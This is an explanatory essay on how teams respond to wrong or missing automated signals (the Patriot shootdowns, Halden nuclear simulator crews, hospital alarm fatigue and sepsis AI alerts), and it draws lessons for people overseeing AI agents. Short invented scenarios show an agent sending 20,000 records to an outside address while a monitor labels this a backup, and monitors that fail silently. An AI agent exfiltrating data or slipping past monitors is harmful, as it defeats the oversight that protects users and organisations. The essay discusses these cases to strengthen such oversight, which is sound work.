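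Several later studies looked at how teams cope with surprises. *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010) compared three kinds of training in 26 teams that flew simulated drones. One group practised fixed procedures, another learned their teammates' jobs, and the third had its routines disrupted during practice. The study recommends disruption for simulator training because it gives teams experience they can apply to new situations.

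*Team coordination dynamics* found that teams without a long history of working together adapted better to unexpected obstacles than teams that had stayed intact. Familiarity does not always help. The adviser on the Vincennes accepted the reports of a descent because he knew the people who made them. An organisation could rotate one member of an oversight team from time to time, although a newcomer needs to learn what colleagues expect to hear.

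*Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (2026) describes training for changes in coordination as understudied, even for emergency teams. Green's participants worked only with people, so his results cannot show how a team should coordinate with an AI monitor. A monitor can keep sending information without limit, while a human colleague who knows that a teammate is busy may wait or shorten the message.

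### Patriot in 2003: when the system was wrong

On the Vincennes, the crew's spoken reports contradicted correct computer data. In the 2003 Iraq war, the errors began in Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. It misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three crew members.

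Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report. The two errors therefore made up 18 per cent of engagements. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, puts the number of coalition flights at about 41,000, so Patriot shot down fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000. Errors were still a large share of its engagements because there were so few enemy missiles. Similarly, an AI monitor that checks thousands of harmless actions for each harmful one can have a very low error rate even when a large share of its alarms are false.

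Patriot operated largely automatically, which the Defense Science Board considered necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. The crews had learned to trust the software. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but according to Hawley, this information was not added to the operators' training or procedures. Their training emphasised rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that found officers had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of focusing mainly on ballistic missiles.

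Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the operators, who largely did what the Army had taught them. Some crews may have had doubts. A television reporter's account in the AI Incident Database describes operators wondering about false targets that the computer had created. But a doubtful crew also needed someone to ask, and the data links between air defence systems were poor. The Defense Science Board writes that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own headquarters. Requiring people to challenge a verdict is of little use if they have no second source of information and cannot reach anyone who has one.

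In both cases, people acted on a label. It may therefore help people overseeing AI to state measurements and classifications separately. For example, "Agent four has sent 20,000 records to an outside address" is a measurement that Tom can check in the network log, while "Agent four is making a backup" is a classification, whether it comes from Monitor B or from Tom. The organisation should also tell reviewers which mistakes a monitor is known to make and show them examples, which the Army failed to do for Patriot's crews.

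The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to have more control and to train on confusing scenarios with events they hadn't been briefed on. An AI oversight team could run one drill in which the monitor's verdict is wrong and the log is right, and another in which the monitor is right but a trusted colleague misreports its verdict. A team that practised only the first drill might learn to distrust the monitor instead of checking the reports it receives.

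## Control-room simulators: crews with conflicting instruments and with AI advice

Nuclear plants train their operators on full-size simulators, where an instructor can make an instrument fail without endangering anyone. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known reason for practising with misleading instruments. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the valve was no longer receiving the signal to open.

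More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. One gauge suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. A supervisor who arrived later suspected the valve, and the crew closed a backup valve about two hours and twenty minutes after the leak began. By then the core was badly damaged, and roughly half of it melted.

### Speech that nuclear crews rehearse

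Besides closed-loop (three-way) communication, nuclear crews rehearse peer checking, in which a colleague confirms that an operator has the right control before the operator moves it. They hold short briefings to update each other and agree on the next step. They also learn to stop when unsure and leave the controls alone until they have settled the doubt.

Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009), in *International HRA Empirical Study*, describe the rules at one plant whose crews took part in simulator experiments in Halden, Norway. Anyone who receives an order repeats it, and the order must name the object and the action. An operator who reads out a value also gives its trend, even in answer to a yes-or-no question. Anyone may call a meeting. The shift supervisor, who leads the crew, learns to let the others speak first to avoid influencing them, but decides alone if there is no time to consult.

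Suppose a reactor operator asks, "Level in steam generator one?" The assisting operator looks at the gauge and answers, "Forty per cent, rising." The reactor operator repeats this, then says, "Close the feedwater valve to steam generator one." The assisting operator replies, "Closing the feedwater valve to steam generator one," and the reactor operator says, "Correct." Before moving the control, the assisting operator points to it, and a third crew member confirms that it belongs to generator one. A minute later the assisting operator reports, "Valve closed. Level forty-four per cent, still rising."

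The last two words matter most, because if the level is still rising with the feedwater shut off, the water must be coming from somewhere else. "Yes, it's closed" would have been true but would have left out the rising level.

Some operators at the plant felt uncomfortable with the formality and answered "Yes" or "OK" instead of repeating the order. Stopping when unsure also has a drawback in an accident, because a leak continues while the crew thinks. Crews at this plant who suspect that they are following the wrong procedure may go back to the start of the general diagnosis procedure, which delays them by several minutes.

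### The same accident with and without a key reading

The Halden experiments were part of a study of human reliability analysis (HRA), a method of estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task. The researchers needed real crews to compare with the estimates, so they invited all 14 crews from one plant. Each crew had a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assisting reactor operator, fewer people than the plant would normally have in an emergency. An expert played the role of everyone outside the control room, speaking to the crew by telephone.

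The accident was a ruptured tube in a steam generator. In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean side. The crew must find which of three steam generators is leaking and isolate it before it overfills, because overfilling could release radiation outdoors.

In the easy version, a tube broke and radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the hard version, a main steam pipe broke at nearly the same time as the tube. The reactor shut down automatically, valves closed off the steam pipes, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation readings on the clean side. The crews still had other signs of the ruptured tube, above all a rising water level in one steam generator.

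| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation readings on the clean side | Present almost at once | Missing |
| Time limit for isolating the generator | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews' times | 10 to 21 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| Median time | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the diagnosis procedure to entering the tube-rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
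| Average time to isolate the generator after that | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

Nearly all the extra time went into diagnosis. Once the crews decided that a tube was broken, they isolated the generator almost as quickly as in the easy version. Every crew eventually isolated it, though in the hard version several did so only when the generator's level gauge read 100 per cent. The time limits were based partly on what instructors expected of a crew, so a crew that missed one had been slower than it should have been but had not lost control of the reactor.

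The written procedure contributed to the delay. The step for detecting a broken tube covered only radiation, which crews could check in three places. When they found none, they continued to the next part of the procedure. Most of them later entered the tube-rupture procedure without a specific instruction to do so, and had to reason from the water level. Another page listed a high water level as grounds for switching, but at least one crew opened that page and overlooked the line.

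With the steam pipes closed off, radiation could not reach the detectors there. Lois and colleagues write that most crews, if not all, failed to consider this, and the crews took the absence of a reading as evidence against a broken tube. The slowest crew took 45 minutes to enter the right procedure, and did so only after finding radiation.

### What separated the faster crews from the slower ones

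Researchers reviewed video recordings of three fast and three slow crews in the hard version. The fastest crew isolated the generator in just under 20 minutes. When its assisting operator reported a large rise in the water level, the reactor operator wanted to move on to a procedure for ending the emergency water injection. The assisting operator suggested that a tube had broken, and the reactor operator agreed. They ordered samples and checked that no feedwater was reaching the generator. The supervisor ordered the switch to the tube-rupture procedure less than four minutes after the report, and the reactor operator then found a written criterion that confirmed the decision.

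One of the slow crews had much of the same information. It had shut off the feedwater to the generator, and its reactor operator had suggested the tube-rupture procedure. But the crew could not explain why the level was rising without radiation, and the supervisor favoured another procedure. They debated the choice in unstructured meetings, and the supervisor took almost seven minutes to decide. While the crew was isolating the generator, he said the diagnosis was still not definite.

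Speaking up was not enough to make a crew fast. In both the fastest crew and the slow one, a member had named the right cause and the crew had made a check that supported it. The suggestion led to a decision in the fastest crew, but nobody in the slow crew had settled what evidence would be enough if the radiation reading never came.

In another slow crew, someone mentioned a broken tube about ten minutes before the supervisor ordered the switch, and nobody acted on it. The two-challenge rule exists for cases like this. A second statement such as "I still think it's a tube rupture. What else would raise the level?" would have required an answer. The same crew had earlier judged the reactor's pressure to be stable when it was falling, apparently because the reactor operator looked at the current value and not the trend. Following the rule about reporting trends would have helped.

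The third slow crew decided early on that the broken steam pipe explained everything and interpreted later signs to fit. Its supervisor did not follow up the reactor operator's suggestions. This resembles what may have happened on the Vincennes, although here the crew's first explanation was partly correct. A steam pipe had broken, but the crew mistakenly stopped looking for a second fault.

The fast crews also had teamwork problems. In one, the supervisor took over the reactor operator's tasks and worked out a strategy without consulting anyone. That crew also spent more than four minutes in a loosely run meeting. It eventually found the right procedure because the supervisor had decided to enter a different one, which happened to include the page with the water-level criterion.

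The researchers had chosen these crews by their times, so they may have been more likely to notice good habits in the fast crews and bad ones in the slow crews. No crew worked without the spoken protocols, so the experiment cannot measure how much those protocols helped. But the crews came from the same plant and had similar training, so equipment and written procedures are less likely to explain the differences. *The International HRA Empirical Study*, the final report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, names teamwork as an important underlying cause of the differences between crews.

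### A relief valve shown as closed

A later part of the hard version nearly recreated the misleading light at Three Mile Island. The crews used a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure and then closed it, but it kept leaking at about 6 per cent of its full flow. The display showed the valve as closed for seven crews and as open for the other seven. The crews had five minutes to order a backup valve closed.

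All seven crews with the "closed" display missed the limit, and all seven with the "open" display met it. If the display made no difference and the seven failures were spread at random among the 14 crews, all seven would fall in the "closed" group once in 3,432 times.

The test was harsh because the procedure required the crews to move straight on to other work, and the reactor's pressure was generally rising or stable when they checked it, which gave them no reason for suspicion. Clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes had passed. The NRC therefore considers it very unlikely that a crew would have looked beyond the display in time. The result doesn't show that the crews would have missed the leak for two hours, as the operators did in 1979.

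A spoken check can do little when everyone answers from the same faulty source. If an indicator shows an open relief valve as closed, a crew can say "Relief valve?", "Closed," and "Closed, correct," and each person will have followed the protocol. To find the leak, someone would have to ask for a measurement that depends on the water itself, such as the pressure or level in the tank that collects it.

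The display that showed "open" was not quite accurate either, since the valve was only slightly open. Every crew still took the right action, because the warning was clear and the procedure specified what to do if the valve failed to close. The difficult case was when the display indicated that nothing was wrong.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

The Halden crews had no AI adviser. An EU-funded research project called Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems (CISC) tested one in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, report on 92 participants, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25. They formed four groups of 23:

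- Group 1 had the alarms without any sorting by importance;
- Group 2 had prioritised alarms and procedures on paper;
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms and procedures on screen;
- Group 4 had everything that Group 3 had, plus an AI system that gave advice.

The AI system detected a fault early, described its likely consequences and listed recovery steps that were shorter than the written procedure and fitted to the situation. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), from the same project, the panel could show the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded.

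Every participant went through three scenarios. In two, there was a problem with the nitrogen that maintains the pressure in a methanol tank, and there were few alarms. In the third, a cooling water failure in another part of the plant set off an alarm flood. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, the time a colleague outside supposedly needed to repair the cooling.

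The AI advice helped a good deal in the two scenarios without an alarm flood. Group 4 reacted faster than Group 3, recovered the pressure sooner and had fewer alarms to deal with. In the flood, the only clear difference was that Group 4 acknowledged more alarms (clicked to confirm having seen them). The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. Group 4 kept the reactor under control for less time, according to a summary table, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

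The third scenario had a flood of alarms, but it was also the most complex, took place in a different part of the plant and had a different goal, so it doesn't by itself show that AI advice fails in a flood. Advice that speeds up a repair is less useful to someone who has to hold a temperature steady until another person makes the repair. To isolate the effect of the flood, the experiment would have needed to test the same fault with few alarms and with many.

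Prioritised alarms helped participants more during the alarm flood than the AI advice did. Group 2 kept the reactor under control for longer than Group 1 (*p* = 0.002) and made fewer errors (*p* = 0.034), although Group 1 set the cooling more accurately. A longer time is better in this scenario because it measures how long the participant kept control, although the published text calls it "response time" and at one point treats the longer time as a drawback. Switching from paper to on-screen procedures made little difference.

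These results need some caution because the comparisons between neighbouring groups involved 96 statistical tests. At the usual threshold of one in 20, about five tests would come out as significant even if none of the changes had any effect. The gains from AI advice in the two calmer scenarios were too large and consistent to dismiss as chance, but the lower error rate with prioritised alarms may be a chance result.

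### What the advice did to people's understanding

Amazu and colleagues examined whether logs of what participants clicked, and when, could predict a mistake, because they regard eye trackers and caps that record brain activity as too intrusive for daily use in a control room. They cite an earlier Halden study that used speech and system data to classify operators' workload. Its classifications were correct about 72 per cent of the time for single operators but 61 per cent for crews, so a crew's workload seems harder to infer from such data.

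The CISC project did collect other measures. Leva's presentation slides, *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety Critical Systems*, include brain recordings from the five minutes after each main alarm and a test of situational awareness. In the test, researchers asked participants which alarm they would check first, why the critical alarm had sounded, and what would change after they acted. These questions correspond fairly well to perceiving, understanding and projecting, Endsley's three levels of situational awareness.

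Participants who followed the AI's suggestions tended to solve the problem earlier and with a lower workload, but they had lower situational awareness than participants who followed the on-screen procedures. The slides give no figures for this, and people who chose to follow the advice may already have differed from the others. The result is still plausible, because in the easiest scenario the group with AI advice opened fewer written procedures, and someone who has not read the procedure has less to compare the advice with.

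None of the four conditions included deliberately wrong advice. When advice is correct, people can follow it without understanding the situation and still score well. Their lack of understanding would show only when the advice was wrong or stopped. One of the project's next steps, according to Leva, is a redesign in which the AI would summarise the situation without giving detailed instructions. That would leave the decision to the operator, although a mistaken summary could also mislead people.

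The experiment also measured individuals rather than crews, so it cannot show whether a second operator would have noticed what the first one missed or whether both would have followed the AI. In a crew, one person might read the AI panel while another watched the plant. This could protect their shared situational awareness, but it could equally mean that neither person knew both the AI's recommendation and the plant's actual condition.

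### What spoken checks cost

The order to close the feedwater valve, its repetition and the confirmation total 17 words, which take about seven seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The order and an "OK" take less than four. The extra three seconds are worthwhile for catching a wrong valve. But at Toledo's average of 52 alarms every ten minutes, one such exchange per alarm would have occupied two people for nearly six of those minutes. At the peak of 281 alarms in ten minutes, the exchanges would have taken 32 minutes.

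Warning times can also be short. Leva's slides describe a model, built from the alarm records of a British oil and gas facility, that predicted the closure of wellhead valves 15 seconds in advance. In that time a crew could complete two such exchanges but would have no time left to look at an instrument.

Meetings take much longer than repetitions, and the Halden data give some idea of how much longer. In the easy version, every crew reached the step on radiation and then moved to the tube-rupture procedure. The time between the two ranged from two seconds to almost three and a half minutes, with a median of about 40 seconds. It included checking the readings, consulting the supervisor and, in several crews, holding a meeting.

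The only crew to miss the limit in the easy version spent nearly three minutes in the meeting and finished a minute and a half late. Lois and colleagues describe its members as well informed and well coordinated, but too thorough for the pace of the accident. The meeting was only part of the reason, because this crew had already taken about eleven minutes to reach the step, compared with six or seven for most crews. The crew with the longest pause still met the limit, so a crew can meet for three minutes and still finish on time if it is quick elsewhere.

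The plant teaches its operators that working slowly and correctly is generally better than working quickly and wrongly, which is sensible as long as the crew knows how much time it has. The researchers faulted the late crew's supervisor, among other things, for paying little attention to how fast the generator was filling. Someone could have opened the meeting with "Level fifty per cent, full in eight minutes. We decide in one." These figures are invented, but the crew could have worked out the real ones from the gauge.

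In the hard version, the meetings that set crews back were those that ended without a decision. One slow crew held two meetings over about six minutes, and then the supervisor sent everyone back to the start of the diagnosis procedure. During an alarm flood, a team could limit a meeting to three points: what the possible explanations are, which reading would tell them apart, and who makes the decision if that reading is unavailable.

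### Applying this to teams that oversee AI

In AI oversight, a close equivalent of the missing radiation reading is a monitor that raises no alert. The agent may be behaving well, but the monitor may also have lost its connection, may not cover that part of the system, or may not be running, as at OpenAI during the attack on Hugging Face. Before taking the lack of alerts as a good sign, a team should ask, "Would this monitor have detected a problem?" Someone could answer by triggering a harmless test alert and confirming that it arrives.

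An escalation trigger that depends on a single sign has the same weakness as the procedure step that checked only radiation. If the trigger for a data theft is an alert from Monitor A, Ines has no clear instruction when Monitor A is down and the network log shows a large transfer. A better trigger would be either the alert or the large transfer. Where two faults can occur together, as the broken pipe and the broken tube did, a team that has found one explanation should keep searching while any reading remains unexplained.

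Giving a value with its trend is an easy habit to adopt. If Farid hears "Twenty thousand records sent, two thousand more every minute," he can judge how long he can wait, which he couldn't do from the total alone.

Other Halden results depend on conditions few AI oversight teams can match. The crews practised the diagnosis procedure at least ten times a year and a tube rupture normally twice. They knew the plant well enough to narrow a rising level with the feedwater closed to a few possible causes. For an AI agent, a strange reading may have many explanations, and there may be no written procedure for any of them. Well-trained crews needed three times as long to diagnose a familiar accident when one expected reading was missing, so a team facing an unfamiliar accident should probably pause the agent before holding its meeting.

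An organisation that wants to add an AI adviser to such a team would learn most from a trial that combines the two experiments. Crews, not individuals, would face the same fault with few alerts and with many, and the adviser would sometimes be wrong. The researchers would record whether each crew made the right decision and how long it took, and ask each member separately what they thought was happening. They could then easily identify crews that reached the right answer only when the adviser did.

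## Hospital wards: false alarms, AI warnings and the two-challenge rule

The simulator crews knew something would go wrong within the hour, but nurses on a hospital ward hear alarms throughout every shift, and most require no action. Many hospitals have added AI systems that warn when a patient may be about to get worse. Hospitals also teach staff the two-challenge rule, and researchers have studied why they speak up or stay silent.

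### Why most warnings of a rare event are false

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are deteriorating. A warning system catches 90 per cent of those 100 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,900. It raises 90 true alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of its 1,080 alarms are true.

The system is right about 90% of deteriorating patients and 90% of stable ones. But there are 99 stable patients for every deteriorating one, so it raises 11 false alarms for every correct one.

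If a share *p* of patients is deteriorating, and the system catches a share *s* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Catching all 100 deteriorating patients would raise this value only to 9 per cent, while cutting the wrong flags from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise it to 48 per cent.

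The rarer the event, the lower a system's false-alarm rate must be for most of its alarms to be true. An AI monitor might check 10,000 actions by an agent, of which ten are harmful. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it raises nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so again only about 8 per cent of its alarms are true.

People who hear many false alarms start to respond slowly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. The reaction is understandable, because a nurse who ignored every alarm in the hospital example would be right 92 per cent of the time and would have more time for other patients. But the nurse would also miss 90 patients whom the system had correctly identified. A patient with an alarm has an 8.3 per cent chance of deteriorating, against 0.11 per cent for a patient without one, so they are about 74 times as likely to need help.

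In 2010, a patient at a well-known American medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### A month of alarms in intensive care

That death was one of the reasons Drew, Harris and colleagues counted hospital alarms for *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014). They recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day.

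A nurse with two patients would hear between two and three of these alarms every ten minutes. This rate is above the process industry's target for a stable plant but well below its flood threshold of ten. A steady stream of meaningless alarms may therefore be enough to cause alarm fatigue, even without a flood.

Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 audible alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms. They looked at all seven traces of the heart's electrical activity and at other signals, such as blood pressure measured inside an artery. An alarm was false, for example, if the monitor reported that the heart had stopped but the artery still showed a pulse. They judged 88.8 per cent of the alarms false. One patient accounted for 45 per cent of the alarms examined, so the overall figure depends heavily on that patient.

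The false-alarm rate also varied widely by type of alarm. About 97 per cent of the alarms for a slow rhythm called ventricular bradycardia were false, but only 32 per cent of those for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. A nurse who had learned from the overall rate to expect false alarms would be wrong about roughly two out of three ventricular fibrillation alarms.

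Even true alarms often called for no action. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168, all life-threatening, lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment.

Drew and colleagues traced many alarms to removable causes. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the alarm limit was 130, so the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. The nurse could have raised the limit to 150. Movement also caused alarms. Brushing one's teeth can imitate ventricular tachycardia on six of the seven traces, and the bedside screen displayed only two. A nurse might have had to print all seven to answer a colleague's challenge with evidence.

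Many hospital alarms are also very short. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A delay before the alarm sounds would prevent many of these, but, as at the Toledo refinery, it would also leave staff less time to respond to a real emergency.

### How earlier alarms affect the response to the next one

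A high number of false alarms does not prove that they slow nurses' responses. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) looked for that link at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which the equipment produced 5,070 alarms. Reviewers decided whether each alarm described the patient's condition correctly and whether it warranted action.

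In intensive care, 76 per cent of the alarms about patients' conditions were correct, but only 13 per cent warranted action. On the general ward, 1 per cent warranted action.

The researchers then selected alarms that could have signalled a threat to life and sounded when no nurse or doctor was in the room. For each one, they measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and counted the alarms that the same patient had set off in the previous two hours that needed no action.

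| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the slowest responses became much slower, but the median did not rise steadily, so a manager who checked only the median would have missed the problem.

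These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but cannot establish it as the cause. A patient who sets off 80 alarms may also need more care, and a busier nurse arrives later regardless of earlier alarms. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload. Nurses outside the room also had little information, because the text message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A later video study by the same group found that the mean response time was more than ten minutes and that less than 1 per cent of alarms were worth acting on, as summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017).

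Evidence from Sweden is more reassuring. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms in three emergency departments. Staff confirmed half of the high-severity alarms within 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour lengthened that time by one second. For low-severity alarms, about five extra alarms an hour had the same effect. Staff apparently kept responding to severe alarms and let the minor ones wait, which is the purpose of prioritising alarms. But confirming an alarm may only require pressing a button, whereas the nurses in Philadelphia had to go and look at the patient.

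### AI warnings for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient, so a reliable warning would be valuable. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released a statistical model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested this model independently in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalizations. It caught only 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its warnings were correct, according to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026).

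Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different method and can be adjusted to each hospital's patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated this version across 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases there.

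The new version was better than the old one at every site, but only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had or developed sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it wrongly flagged 4 per cent of patients without sepsis. Four out of five patients it flagged there did not have sepsis, because fewer than 2 per cent of all patients did.

Alerts outnumber flagged patients because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. If a hospital acted on every score above the threshold, staff would evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The cut-off score that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a doctor who moves between hospitals cannot assume that a score of 30 means the same thing in both.

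Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts. In their simulation, silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the total, although most of the remaining alerts were still false. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model at three hospitals near Boston without showing its scores to staff. But when they simulated eight hours of silence, its predictions of which patients were about to develop sepsis became little better than chance. They think early false alarms suppressed later warnings about the same patients, when those warnings would have mattered.

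Tuttle and colleagues used the version without local adjustment, which probably made the results worse. The way they scored the alerts may also overstate the loss. A team that receives a warning at noon has some reason to watch the patient at three o'clock, even if the system has issued no more warnings. But the noon warning helps later only if someone remembers it and passes it on at the change of shift.

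### What happened to the patients

Alert counts do not show whether patients benefit, and few studies have checked. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of the 11 studies it reviewed measured clinical outcomes in practice.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two randomised trials. In one, at an American emergency department, a system put a warning in the records of 285 patients with sepsis and automatically notified a pharmacist, while another 313 patients received standard care. The system cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over 28 days, patients in the warning group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. The trial cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of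 involving a second professional, the pharmacist.

In the second trial, at a hospital in Thailand, an AI alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60 to 68 per cent. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Both trials compared patients who had sepsis, so the results do not measure how much staff time false alarms took up or how much unnecessary treatment they led to among other patients.

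The evidence on deaths is less secure. In a study of five hospitals, patients whose doctors or nurses confirmed an AI warning within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than other patients, after statistical adjustment. But the study did not assign response times at random, and staff may have responded fastest on calm shifts, when patients would have received better care anyway. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) describes another emergency department, where deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after nurses began to receive AI alerts. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to the fall.

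AI warnings can therefore speed up treatment, and they may save lives in hospitals that respond well to them. Patient outcomes and recent false-alert counts come from different studies, so it is unclear how many false alerts a ward can receive before the benefit disappears.

### The two-challenge rule and its phrases

A doctor or nurse who thinks a colleague has misread a warning has to say so. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course that two US government departments developed for health care, teaches the two-challenge rule for doing this. On a ward, the second challenge should add evidence if possible. If that fails, the next step is to call someone more senior or act to protect the patient. The rule makes speaking up a duty, so a challenge should feel less like a personal attack.

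The course also teaches three phrases of increasing strength, known by the initials CUS:

- "I am concerned";
- "I am uncomfortable";
- "This is a safety issue".

Because everyone has learned the same phrases, a colleague who hears the third one should know that it means stop and listen. The phrases contain no evidence, though, so the speaker has to add what they have seen. Trainers recommend that the speaker say what they see and think and also ask how the other person sees it, a technique they call advocacy and inquiry.

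A challenge can help even if the person making it has not found the cause, as long as it gets someone to look. In a doctor's account on KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, a patient's blood pressure had dropped during an operation, and the doctor asked the surgeons an explicit question. They searched the wound with that question in mind and found a surgical instrument blocking the flow of blood back to the heart, rather than ongoing bleeding. They quickly corrected the problem.

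Pian-Smith and colleagues tested the training in 2009 with junior anaesthetists in a simulated operating theatre. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that the anaesthetists challenged other doctors more often and more effectively after learning the rule. The study is good evidence that people can learn to speak up in a simulation, but it could not measure what happens to real patients.

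Later research has not filled that gap. In *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) reviewed attempts to make health workers more willing to speak up and noted how little research there was. Newer courses still teach the same methods. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) describes a 200-minute session in which new nurses learn the two-challenge rule, the CUS phrases and "check-back" (the hospital name for closed-loop communication), then practise them in virtual reality.

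More challenges help patients only if somebody acts on them. Suppose nurses notice 100 dangerous mistakes, and training raises the number they challenge from 40 to 70. If doctors check the evidence after half of the challenges, the number of mistakes they catch rises from 20 to 35. But if doctors find the extra challenges tiresome and start checking after only a quarter of all challenges, the number they catch falls to 17 or 18. Training only the people who challenge could therefore bring no improvement, so hospitals should also teach doctors how to answer.

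### Rank and silence

In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) asked 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors how they would react to colleagues' mistakes in written scenarios. Depending on the details, 74 to 96 per cent said they would speak up if a supervisor failed to check a prescription. Staff without a managerial role found the decision harder and felt less comfortable about it.

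People may not act as they expect to. In *Walking the Plank*, a laboratory experiment, participants watched a research assistant test a bench. Of the 28 who had a safety concern, 16 did not mention it. Those 16 were a third of the 48 participants who stayed silent. The group was small and the situation artificial, but the result suggests that a team leader who treats silence as agreement may miss safety concerns.

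In *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* (2024), more than a third of health care trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain reported staying silent in a risky situation. Many of the same trainees spoke up at other times, since 69 per cent had prevented a colleague's error in the previous month.

Cancer staff interviewed for *Trade-offs between voice and silence* worried about damaging relationships with colleagues, and even more about undermining a colleague in front of a patient. They often pointed out mistakes with gestures or indirect questions, which did not always work. An agreed phrase could help because staff would understand it clearly and it would not sound like an accusation to the patient.

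*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) notes that nurses sometimes cannot reach the doctor responsible for a patient who is getting worse. Training cannot solve this problem because the nurse has nobody to challenge, so the hospital has to specify whom to call next.

### An invented example: the nurse, the doctor and the all-clear

A woman with a fever arrived in the emergency department forty minutes ago. Her bedside monitor sounds an alarm because she is breathing 31 times a minute. The hospital's AI system gives her a sepsis score of 9, far below its alert threshold of 30. Dr Weiss takes the low score as an all-clear and says the monitor has been giving wrong breathing rates all evening.

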